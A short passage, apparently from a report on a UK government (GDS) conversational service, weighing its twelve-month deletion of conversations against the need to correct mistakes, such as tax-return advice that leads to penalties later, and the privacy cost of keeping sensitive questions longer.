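GDS deletes conversations after twelve months, which is too soon for some mistakes to come to light. Someone who asks about a tax return in May might not hear about a penalty until the following summer, after the conversation is gone. Keeping conversations for longer would help with corrections, but it would also leave more sensitive questions on government servers.
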